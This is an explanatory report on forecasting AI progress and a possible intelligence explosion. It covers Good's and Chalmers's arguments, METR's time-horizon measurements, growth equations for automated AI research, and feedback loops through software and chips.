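# Extrapolating AI progress and preparing for a possible intelligence explosion

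## What an intelligence explosion would be

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI systems that do the research needed to build better AI systems. In the sense most relevant to current debate, advances that would otherwise take years would arrive within months or less. For decades, people discussed the idea mostly in internet forums, popular books and small workshops. The philosopher David Chalmers called this neglect a shame in *The Singularity* (2010). AI companies have since made the question a practical one. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, and that the leading companies aim to automate AI research and development (R&D). The paper has 22 authors, including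 people from OpenAI and Anthropic, two of those companies.

### Good's argument and the premise it lacks

The original argument is short. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. With the steps written out separately, the argument runs like this:

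1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines.
3. So it could design a machine better than any that people could design. If people designed the first machine, the new one would be better than the first.
4. The new machine would be a better designer still, and could repeat the step, as could its successor.
5. So machine intelligence would leave human intelligence far behind.

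Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make. He left the repetition in step 4 implicit, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He also wrongly expected the machine by 2000, but his argument doesn't depend on that date.

Chalmers shows that the argument needs only a single ability, not a machine that beats people at everything, provided that a machine with more of that ability can build machines with proportionately more of it again. Programming skill is one of his candidates. The conclusion is weaker, however, because an explosion in programming skill would raise other abilities only to the extent that they correlate with it, and that extent may differ for each ability.

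The real gap is between steps 4 and 5, because an endless series of improvements may add up to little or take a long time. The missing premise, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. In his example of how it could fail, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, 2.5% in the one after, and so on. Every machine in that series is better than its designer, as Good said, but the series never gets more than about 21% above where it started. The thesis could also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems aren't better designers.

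Good's reasoning doesn't establish whether progress would speed up, which depends on how long each improvement takes as well as how large it is. Suppose each machine works twice as fast as the one that designed it. If each improvement takes three times as much work to find as the last, each generation takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down even though the designers keep getting better. If each improvement takes only 1.5 times as much work, each generation takes three quarters as long as the last, and progress speeds up.

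Hardly anyone who works on the question now disputes that the premise is needed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's word "unquestionably" because an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if one slow step holds up the rest. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, goes further and calls the growth assumptions behind the idea scientifically implausible. Chan and colleagues, who think an explosion is possible and urge governments to prepare, list diminishing returns first among the obstacles. The dispute is now about whether designers improve faster than problems get harder in AI research, which researchers can try to measure.

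### How developers make AI systems better

Good thought that the designers of an ultraintelligent machine would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought. Developers have mostly taken a different approach. A modern AI model is a program built around a very large set of numbers, which together determine its output for any input. During training, computers work through huge amounts of text and other data, or through practice tasks, and adjust the numbers little by little to improve the outputs. After training, the developer runs the model to answer questions or carry out tasks, which specialists call inference. Both stages use computing power, or "compute", which is the quantity of calculation that the available chips can perform. A developer can run as many copies of a model at once as its chips allow, which is a large part of why a model able to do research would matter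 much more than one additional able researcher.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The tasks might be mathematics problems or programming jobs. The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems at a given time, including those that companies have not released.

AI research involves several kinds of work. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes a cycle of choosing research questions, designing experiments, and building, testing and refining new systems. Researchers write code to try out ideas, run experiments (often by training small models) and put what worked into a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into the final training runs that produced its released models.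 Chan and colleagues say large runs can take three months or more. "Automating AI research" can therefore mean anything from having a model write the code to letting it decide which ideas get computing power.

A developer can build a better model by using more computing power (compute) for training or by using existing compute more efficiently. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute is needed to reach a fixed level of capability. In a simple illustration, Cunningham and colleagues report that better methods cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. They add that a fuller account would consider what models can do in practice and how the gains differ between small and large models. Running costs also fall when a trained model of the same ability needs less compute to do the same work.

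A 700-fold gain over seven years is a little over nine doublings, or one about every nine months. Growth of this kind is exponential, meaning that the quantity multiplies by the same factor in each equal stretch of time. The time it takes to double, called its doubling time, is therefore constant. In proportional terms the growth isn't speeding up, though many people are misled because the curve already looks like an explosion on an ordinary chart. Growth accelerates in proportional terms when the doubling time gets shorter.

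### Three things people mean by the phrase

There is no standard vocabulary for an intelligence explosion. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) collected definitions from Good's onwards and found that most of the terms were coined once and never reused. Some definitions concern machines, and others concern the whole economy, such as world output growing by more than 30% a year. Three meanings matter most for AI progress.

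Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration in which advances that would otherwise take years happen in months or less. Their definition does not require growth to continue forever or to end at any particular level of ability. It is a bit vague, since someone has to decide what counts as a year's worth of progress, and they acknowledge in the paper's notes that this is tricky to define precisely.

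Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case in which AI systems are enough to accelerate progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute. A speed-up that happens because a company has bought more chips does not count, and neither does a single jump to a higher but steady rate, since the rate has to keep rising. Acceleration can meet this definition and still stop later, for instance because an easily improved part of the work cannot be improved any further.

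In its strictest sense, an "intelligence explosion" is growth without limit in finite time, and Cunningham and colleagues use the term only in this sense. Chalmers quotes an old argument by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in which machines that design computers double their own speed after two years, then after one year, then six months, then three, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, so the speed would pass any finite number before the four years were over. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this. He takes such a result as a sign that the equations must stop fitting reality at some earlier point, though they might fit well over a large range before that. He also shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity in finite time.

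A hypothetical example shows how much the meanings of "intelligence explosion" can differ. Suppose AI capability doubles on some scale in the first year, and the numbers of people and chips stay fixed from then on.

| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Self-sustaining acceleration? | Progress ten times as fast after | Infinite on paper after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | No | Never | Never |
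| 99% | Yes | About 90 years | 100 years |
| 75% | Yes | About 3.6 years | 4 years |

In theory, the middle row meets the strictest definition, but for most of a century nobody living through it would call it an explosion. It would also need more than two hundred doublings, far more than any physical system is likely to allow. The bottom row would count as an explosion even if the doublings stopped after the first tenfold speed-up, when a year of progress at the old pace would take about five weeks. The strictest definition therefore picks out the wrong cases for anyone concerned with consequences, which depend on the pace of progress.

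From here on, "intelligence explosion" means an acceleration, driven by AI doing AI research, that packs years of AI progress into months or less. This definition does not require progress to become infinite, and "self-sustaining acceleration" keeps its separate meaning. Chan and colleagues focus on an explosion driven by software alone, using roughly the chips that already exist, because improved software can be used in research almost immediately, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They say self-sustaining acceleration is necessary for that kind of explosion, but the 99% row shows that it is not sufficient on any timescale people care about. AI could also help design and produce chips, and Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* treats these as additional feedback loops.

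"Recursive self-improvement" is even more ambiguous. METR, a research organisation that measures what frontier AI systems can do, notes that some people apply the term to any feedback from AI capabilities to better AI, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself with no human help. Ord uses it for everything from humans doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. This report also uses the broad meaning, AI systems contributing to the making of better AI systems, and so must state the degree of the contribution each time. Otherwise the claim that recursive self-improvement "has begun" may be either trivial or astonishing. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that researchers' use of AI tools looks to some observers like the first stage of Good's loop and to others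 like the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

### Four questions that need separate answers

Arguments about an intelligence explosion often go wrong because the participants are answering different questions. One question is how capable the most advanced AI systems are now. Someone with full access to the companies' systems could answer much of it, but outsiders would find it harder, partly because companies use new systems internally first. A surprisingly capable system doesn't prove that progress is accelerating, since it might be the result of steady progress that outsiders hadn't seen.

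Whether the trend continues over the next few years depends on everything that drives it, including money, chips and the number of researchers. A person can expect it to continue without expecting an intelligence explosion. Another five years of steady exponential growth would produce systems far beyond today's, even if the doubling time stayed the same.

Good's missing premise leaves open whether AI progress will speed itself up. The overall trend can hide how strong this feedback loop is. If AI systems contribute more and more to research while the supply of new chips grows more slowly, the two changes could cancel out, and a chart of progress would show a straight line even as the feedback loop got stronger. The line could also bend upwards because of a burst of spending on chips, with AI's own contribution unchanged.

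What to do before anyone knows the answers depends on what is at stake, how long preparations take, and how much harm a badly designed measure could do. Chan and colleagues argue that governments would have to prepare in advance, because progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. They also warn that a poorly made rule could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. A low probability of an explosion does not settle whether to prepare. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought even a small chance of an explosion was reason enough to work out what forms it might take and whether people could influence the outcome.

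## The view that measured trends can be extended

The simplest way to forecast AI progress is to choose a measure of what AI systems can do, plot it against time and extend the line. This doesn't require a theory of intelligence. It also doesn't require settling Good's missing premise, because the line already reflects the effects of whatever has driven progress so far, including AI's own contribution to research.

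The case for extending measured trends rests mostly on experience. A trend line that has stayed straight for years often stays straight for another year or two, and anyone who predicts a bend has to explain what will cause it and why it will come now. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, counts short extensions of steady trends among the predictions that people get right in practice, even though it rejects them as a way to date superhuman AI.

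### From timed tasks to a trend line

The best-known trend in AI is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) started with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, that a computer can score. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take people a few seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to work from, takes about an hour. The longest tasks take up to 30 hours.

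Professionals with about five years' experience on average were then timed doing the tasks, in more than 800 attempts that took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it, an average that keeps one very slow person from dominating. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

Each AI model tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. Models fail more often on longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results:

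*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the model's chance of success at a task that takes people time *t*. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half, so the model succeeds half the time when *t* equals *h*. This makes *h* the model's 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a typical β, a model with a horizon of 100 minutes has about an 80% chance at a 20-minute task and a 12% chance at a 1,000-minute task.

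The last step is to plot the horizons of successive frontier models against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height, and fit a straight line. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. The fitted line shows the horizon doubling every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single point, because a set of tasks that happens to be easy for AI raises every model's horizon together. Even a large error in the level of an exponential trend changes its projected dates fairly little. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, AI would reach any given horizon about 3.3 doublings later than projected, which is less than two years if horizons double every 207 days.

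The horizon measures an amount of human labour, which a model may get through in much less time, and not how long an AI can work independently (METR 2026). It also depends on which humans are timed. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the AI models' success rates fitted the contractors' times. A "two-hour" task may therefore take ten minutes for someone who already knows the project.

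Epoch AI, a research institute, builds its capabilities index from benchmark scores rather than task times. A statistical model assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model a capability, using the values that together best fit all the known scores. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the index can compare an old model with a new one that never took the same test. The index points have no natural unit, but Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb for interpreting them in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Among the models METR has measured, about five index points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, a gain of 15 points would mean a horizon eight times as long.

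### How the choice of period changes the forecast

METR (2026) revised its measurements in January, using 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time since 2019 came out at 196 days, close to the paper's 207. It was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. These differences compound quickly. The table shows when the horizon would reach a month of human work (167 hours) and a year (2,000 hours) at each rate, starting from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model released in November 2025.

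| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days (2019–2025) | 3.4-fold | September 2028 | September 2030 |
| 131 days (since 2023) | 7-fold | September 2027 | December 2028 |
| 89 days (since 2024) | 17-fold | February 2027 | December 2027 |

All three rows extrapolate the same series. Whoever draws the line has to decide whether progress changed pace around 2024, and the data alone can't settle that. A recent period reflects current methods of building AI but contains few models. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in their 2024–2025 trend because it rested on only seven models. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, or 5-fold to 11-fold growth a year, and gives no range for the 89-day figure. METR also lacks the capacity to measure every model, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier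 AI Models*, the page where it posts new results.

The choice of tasks matters too. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old set of tasks and 131 with the new one. The new set lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, so the trend got steeper although the models hadn't changed. People had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. By comparison, some errors that sound serious make little difference. In March METR (2026) described a modelling mistake whose correction cut recent horizons by up to 20%, which is roughly a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress at the 131-day rate.

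In November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It uses longer and more open-ended tasks, because the old ones had become almost too easy for the best models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing the news outlet The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth a year, which falls between the two faster rows of the table. For a forecast of the next year or so, a doubling time of three to five months therefore seems a better starting point than the seven months that made the chart famous. For longer forecasts, the long-run rate deserves more weight, because a fast stretch of two or three years may end.

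### How past forecasts have fared

METR's original trend has been public long enough to check. Extending its 207-day doubling time from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025 gives about ten hours for September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra. The reported figure, a work week, is about four times that. Even the faster pace that Kwa and colleagues measured among 2024 models, a doubling every 143 days, gives only 21 hours. Growth was already ahead of the trend when METR reported in January that it had been about sixfold in the nine months since the paper, compared with 2.5-fold at the long-run rate. The task sets differ, so this is a loose comparison, but extending the old trend was too cautious, though still more accurate than expecting it to flatten.

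Some well-informed forecasters also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI. That estimate is very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives its range as 1.3 to 3 times, so Greenblatt's upper figure is still just possible.

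Forecasters have also overestimated progress. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become superhuman. As Naam reads its forecast, AI systems should by now be completing software tasks that take people months, and tasks of more than a year by the end of 2027. They currently complete tasks that take people a work week, well short of the forecast. Yet Zvi judges the speed-up at Anthropic to be several months ahead of the same scenario.

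Both grades can be right, and a single verdict on whether the scenario is "on track" would hide the difference between them. The scenario's forecast seems to have been too high for task length and too low for research speed, which suggests that AI can speed up research considerably before it can do months of work unaided. This is a problem for anyone who uses the time horizon to predict when an intelligence explosion will happen, because the link between the two was part of the forecast.

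AI Futures shortened its timelines in November, after METR's assessment. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction but thinks some people are going too far. He disagrees with AI Futures, putting the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI R&D in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to such an AI by the end of 2028. He also complains that many forecasters had ignored months of similar statements from OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, their recent agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they changed their forecasts together in response to one report.

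### Objections to extending the line

The most common objection is that computing power can't keep growing at this rate. Kwa and colleagues agree that slower growth in compute could slow the trend, though better algorithms would partly make up for it. As a rough calculation, suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, and the horizon follows their combined fifteenfold growth. If compute growth fell to twofold, a doubling time of 131 days would lengthen to about 200 days, and if compute stopped growing, to about 320. The real effect would probably be greater, because researchers need compute to find better algorithms. Still, on these assumptions a compute slowdown would delay long horizons by a few years but not prevent them. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in compute, data or algorithms at Anthropic over the next 12 months, but has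 little confidence in that conclusion.

Another objection is that whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale. Researchers often say that chess programs improve linearly, because their Elo ratings rise by similar amounts each year. But Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and on that measure the same progress is exponential. If a program gains 100 Elo points every year, its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by about 1.8 every year. Both descriptions are correct, and the same is true of measures of general AI capability. A gain of five index points may be the same improvement as one doubling of the horizon, even though only the doubling sounds explosive.

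This objection doesn't affect a forecast that models will have a particular ability by a particular date. If models will complete month-long tasks by September 2027, that is true whether the chart shows hours, logarithms or index points. But the scale affects which curve looks straight, and so which curve people extend. Ord compares the time horizon to the mean time between failures that engineers use for machines. When a system goes from 99% to 99.9% reliability, that measure grows tenfold, while the success rate rises by less than one percentage point. At 100% the measure is infinite. So the horizon could rise sharply, even to infinity, when a model becomes fully reliable at the kinds of task in METR's set. The model might still lack abilities that those tasks don't test, such as creativity or learning from experience as it works.

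*If Anyone Builds It* raises a different objection, that a trend line doesn't show which levels matter. Its example is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts text. Perplexity follows a straight line, but nobody could have said in advance which level of perplexity would correspond to which level of chess skill. This is a good objection to perplexity and to index points, but it has less force against the time horizon, which is measured in hours of human work. Kwa and colleagues chose one month as their milestone because new employees start to be worth their pay at around that point, and because the AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that outperforms most experts who are given a month for any task could found companies and make scientific discoveries. They add that a one-month horizon on software tasks alone would be a weaker milestone.

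Even in software, the task lengths on METR's chart don't carry over directly to real work. Kwa and colleagues found that models do worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those with little feedback, although performance on these improved at a similar rate. Naam estimates that models achieve 80% success only on real research tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than an extrapolation from the capabilities index implies. A constant 33-fold gap would equal about five doublings, or a delay of less than two years if task length doubles every 131 days. But Naam also claims that the gap is growing, which would be a more serious problem for extrapolation.

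OpenAI's figures partly support him. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the success rate of its AI agents on real tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to those two points in each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling time of roughly five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, whereas in METR's original data the two horizons doubled at almost the same rate. A fit to two points is crude, but it is plausible that AI is quickly getting better at sometimes finishing long pieces of real work, and much more slowly at finishing short ones dependably. Sometimes finishing long tasks may be enough to speed up research at a company that can easily check the results, but the 80% horizon matters more to anyone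 who needs to leave the AI unsupervised.

The most serious problem with extending trends is that scores on tasks AI can already attempt are weak evidence about tasks it can't do at all. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When every score is zero, there is no trend to extend, and the scores are compatible with success next year or in twenty years.

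People usually raise this point as a reason to expect less from AI. Ege Erdil's *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025) argues that it is more often a reason to expect more. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne reasoned that computers could only do work for which a programmer could write out the rules, and machine learning overturned this within a decade. A 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do left out programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions, because those abilities weren't yet worth discussing. More recently, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. He started from the tasks that current systems could take over, which account for about 20% of wages, and counted only 23% of those as worth automating. Erdil accepts this as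 an estimate for a better version of today's language models, but he expects most of the gains to come from work that AI can't yet do.

For such work, he starts from the human brain, which proves that the tasks are possible with limited energy and data. He guesses that AI developers have used at most 10³⁰ calculations in total, and that evolution needed at most 10⁴⁵ to find the brain's learning method. If the amount developers need could equally well lie at any power of ten in between, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three steps out of fifteen, giving a 20% chance of reaching it. He halves this because the model may be wrong, then says the true figure should be well above 10% because developers can make up for a worse learning method with more computing power. The even spread across fifteen powers of ten expresses ignorance, so the percentage deserves little trust. His examples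 are better evidence, because they show people repeatedly mistaking the limits of the AI in front of them for the limits of AI. Anyone who extends a trend line fitted to today's tasks can make the same mistake.

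## The view that AI doing AI research will speed itself up

Trend lines for AI capabilities come mostly from years when people did nearly all the research. A company could add researchers only as fast as it could hire them. If AI systems take over the work, that limit disappears, and progress may outpace the old trend. People who expect an intelligence explosion therefore directly model the feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research.

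AI researchers disagree about whether automating AI research would lead to explosive growth. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies. The company researchers can see systems that the academics can't, but they also have more reason to believe in their employers' plans, so an outsider can't tell from this disagreement which group to trust.

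### From thousands of researchers to millions

Frontier AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, and a new researcher takes decades to raise and educate. A company could copy an AI researcher, and Chan and colleagues estimate how many copies OpenAI's chips could run. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way.

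This count is generous because it uses all the computing power that OpenAI has for running models, including what now serves its customers, and assumes that an AI with expert ability needs no more computing power than today's systems. Eth and Davidson warn that it could need far more at first. If an AI has to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. They expect AI to become more efficient soon afterwards, so the high initial requirement would only delay the huge workforce.

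Nobody knows how much faster research would go with so many workers. Chan and colleagues suggest imagining a tenth as many researchers, in which case AI progress would probably slow dramatically. Eth and Davidson guess that the doubling time of AI software's efficiency would fall from about six months to one or two months. That is a three- to sixfold speed-up from perhaps a thousand times as many workers, so they already assume that most of the extra labour is wasted.

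A speed-up of this kind becomes a feedback loop only when the AI workers improve AI. If they find a method that halves the computing power each of them needs, the company can run twice as many on the same chips, and the larger workforce looks for the next improvement. Chan and colleagues estimate that even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

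Other technologies also help to improve themselves, as when engineers use computers to design better computer chips, and this hasn't caused an explosion. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it could do a much larger share of the work. If AI did half of a research project instantly and people did the rest, the project would go at most twice as fast. If AI did 90%, it could go ten times as fast, and if AI did 99%, a hundred times. Most of the acceleration therefore comes from automating the last few tasks, which is why this view depends heavily on full or nearly full automation.

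The argument requires AI to fully automate only one field. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an earlier and more popular version of the case, responds to doubts that AI can do every job by saying that it has to automate "just AI research". Chan and colleagues add that this field may well be automated before most others, because the work happens on computers, has many clear measures of success, and is what AI companies know best, since they do it themselves.

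### The equation behind the loop

Most models of the loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research improves technology. In the form that Ord gives, it is:

*dA/dt* = δ *L*^λ *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the efficiency of AI software, and *dA/dt* is how fast it improves. *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, they produce only 41% more, because they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

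Dividing both sides by *A* gives the proportional growth rate:

growth rate of *A* = δ *L*^λ / *A*^β

With a fixed number of human researchers, the top of the fraction stays the same while the bottom grows, so progress slows. To keep a steady pace, the workforce has to keep growing, and λ times its growth rate must equal β times the growth rate of efficiency.

This lets researchers learn about the loop before AI takes over the work. The ratio λ/β, called the returns to research, is how many times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If effort had doubled every two years while efficiency doubled every year, the returns would be 2. According to Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the conventional way to judge whether an explosion would happen is to check whether algorithms have improved faster than research effort has grown.

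The equation changes when AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power available, *C*, multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, so *L* = *CA*. Putting this into the equation gives:

*dA/dt* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of *A* = δ *C*^λ *A*^(λ−β)

Higher efficiency now speeds up progress by enlarging the workforce, but it also slows progress because the easy improvements are gone. If the supply of chips stays fixed, progress accelerates when λ is greater than β, or equivalently, when the returns to research are above one. In Good's argument, the returns are about 1.7 if each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, and about 0.63 if it takes three times as much.

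Humanity may once have been in a loop like this. Ord describes the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years the human population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and better technology fed more people. The link between technology and population weakened once richer societies stopped having more children. AI workers would restore it, because each improvement in AI would again increase the number of minds working on the next.

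Small differences in the exponents matter a lot. The table shows what happens for three values of the exponent 1 + λ − β when the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

| Exponent on *A* | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 42 months | 242 months |
| 1 | The same | 12 months | 120 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 3.4 months | 70 months |

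Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient. All three rows start at the same pace, but ten doublings take 20 years in the top row and less than six in the bottom row. An observer would struggle to tell the rows apart during the first two doublings, which take about 26 months in the top row and 22 in the bottom row.

### How fast the equation says it would go

Chan and colleagues use measured values in the equation, with λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01. These are averages of central estimates for three areas of AI research. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is about the current pace for software. With these values, progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months.

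The value of λ, 1.40, is odd because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would multiply progress by 2.6, as if they never got in each other's way. In Ord's version of the equation, λ can't be above 1. The value of λ doesn't affect whether progress accelerates, which depends only on the ratio of λ to β, but it does affect how soon. With the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months if λ is 1 and 44 months if λ is 0.5. So even an exact estimate of the returns to research isn't enough to date an explosion. The times for all three values of λ also leave out any immediate jump from replacing thousands of people with millions of AI workers, which would bring the date forward.

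Even with returns below one, progress could be rapid for a while. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which the returns are 0.7 and software efficiency takes one month to double when full automation arrives. The first five doublings then take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although progress keeps slowing, software becomes roughly 30 times as efficient in ten months. At their estimate of the recent pace, a doubling every six months, those gains would have taken two and a half years. If the returns were 3 instead, the doublings after the first would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

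I find the slowing case more useful for planning because it doesn't require the disputed condition that returns exceed one, though it still relies on a guess about the size of the initial jump.

### What the equation leaves out

An AI workforce can improve by growing or by becoming more capable, and the equation properly models only growth. Ord says it describes an efficiency or labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats the result as something like a lower bound, because AI workers could also choose to make their successors more intelligent whenever that would help more.

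Chan and colleagues try to cover both meanings of *A*. If *A* measures how efficiently a model runs, doubling it doubles the number of workers, and the equation follows directly. If *A* measures how efficiently a developer can train a model of a given ability, doubling it gives better workers instead of more of them. Here Chan and colleagues have to assume that research ability rises in step with *A*, which they admit is questionable. The assumption could be too pessimistic, since many mediocre researchers may never match one brilliant one, or too optimistic, if extra training makes models better at many things but only slightly better at research. The existing estimates of the returns use training efficiency, so they rest on this weaker version of the argument.

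The returns must also fall below one eventually, because a fixed set of chips can do only so much. Eth and Davidson see no reason for that limit to lie just above the first AI that can do all AI research. Humans were the first animals on Earth able to do science, and are probably not the best possible scientists. Developers will also probably train such an AI with far more computation than a human brain uses between birth and adulthood, which suggests that better training methods exist. This is good evidence that there is room for improvement, but it is little evidence of how quickly anyone could find those methods.

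A shortage of data could also hold progress back. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly got around this by having models attempt problems and learn from their successes. This method suits AI research because an AI can change some code and quickly see whether the result is better. It works less well in biology, where experiments are slow and expensive. An intelligence explosion might therefore produce AI systems that are extraordinary at programming and AI research well before any that are extraordinary at biology.

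### Chalmers's argument from intelligence itself

Chalmers's 2010 version of the argument has no workers or chips in it. It concerns three levels of AI: human-level AI, AI more intelligent than any human, and superintelligence, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues as follows:

1. There will be human-level AI.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human.
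3. If there is AI more intelligent than any human, there will soon be superintelligence.
4. So there will be superintelligence.

Chalmers supports step 1 partly by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without planning it. Step 2 assumes that people will build human-level AI by a method they can easily improve. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't refine the method to produce ever more intelligent children. Current AI fits the assumption much better, since developers regularly get more capable models from more computing power or better training. Step 3 relies on the proportionality thesis, the premise missing from Good's argument.

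He makes every step conditional on nothing getting in the way. Disasters, a shortage of resources, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention could each stop the process. This condition makes the argument easier to accept but less useful as a forecast, because governments and companies may well intervene.

Chalmers's argument doesn't require progress to accelerate. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence grows tenfold in about 24 generations. That takes six years if a generation takes three months, and 48 years if it takes two years. Chalmers uses "soon" to mean within decades, so even 48 years might count. Someone can therefore accept his argument and still doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen. The economic models add a timescale, but they do so by measuring efficiency, which is much easier to quantify than intelligence.

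### Chips and factories

So far the supply of chips has stayed fixed. Forethought adds two more feedback loops, making three in all:

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods.
- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips and better ways of making them.
- In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and run them.
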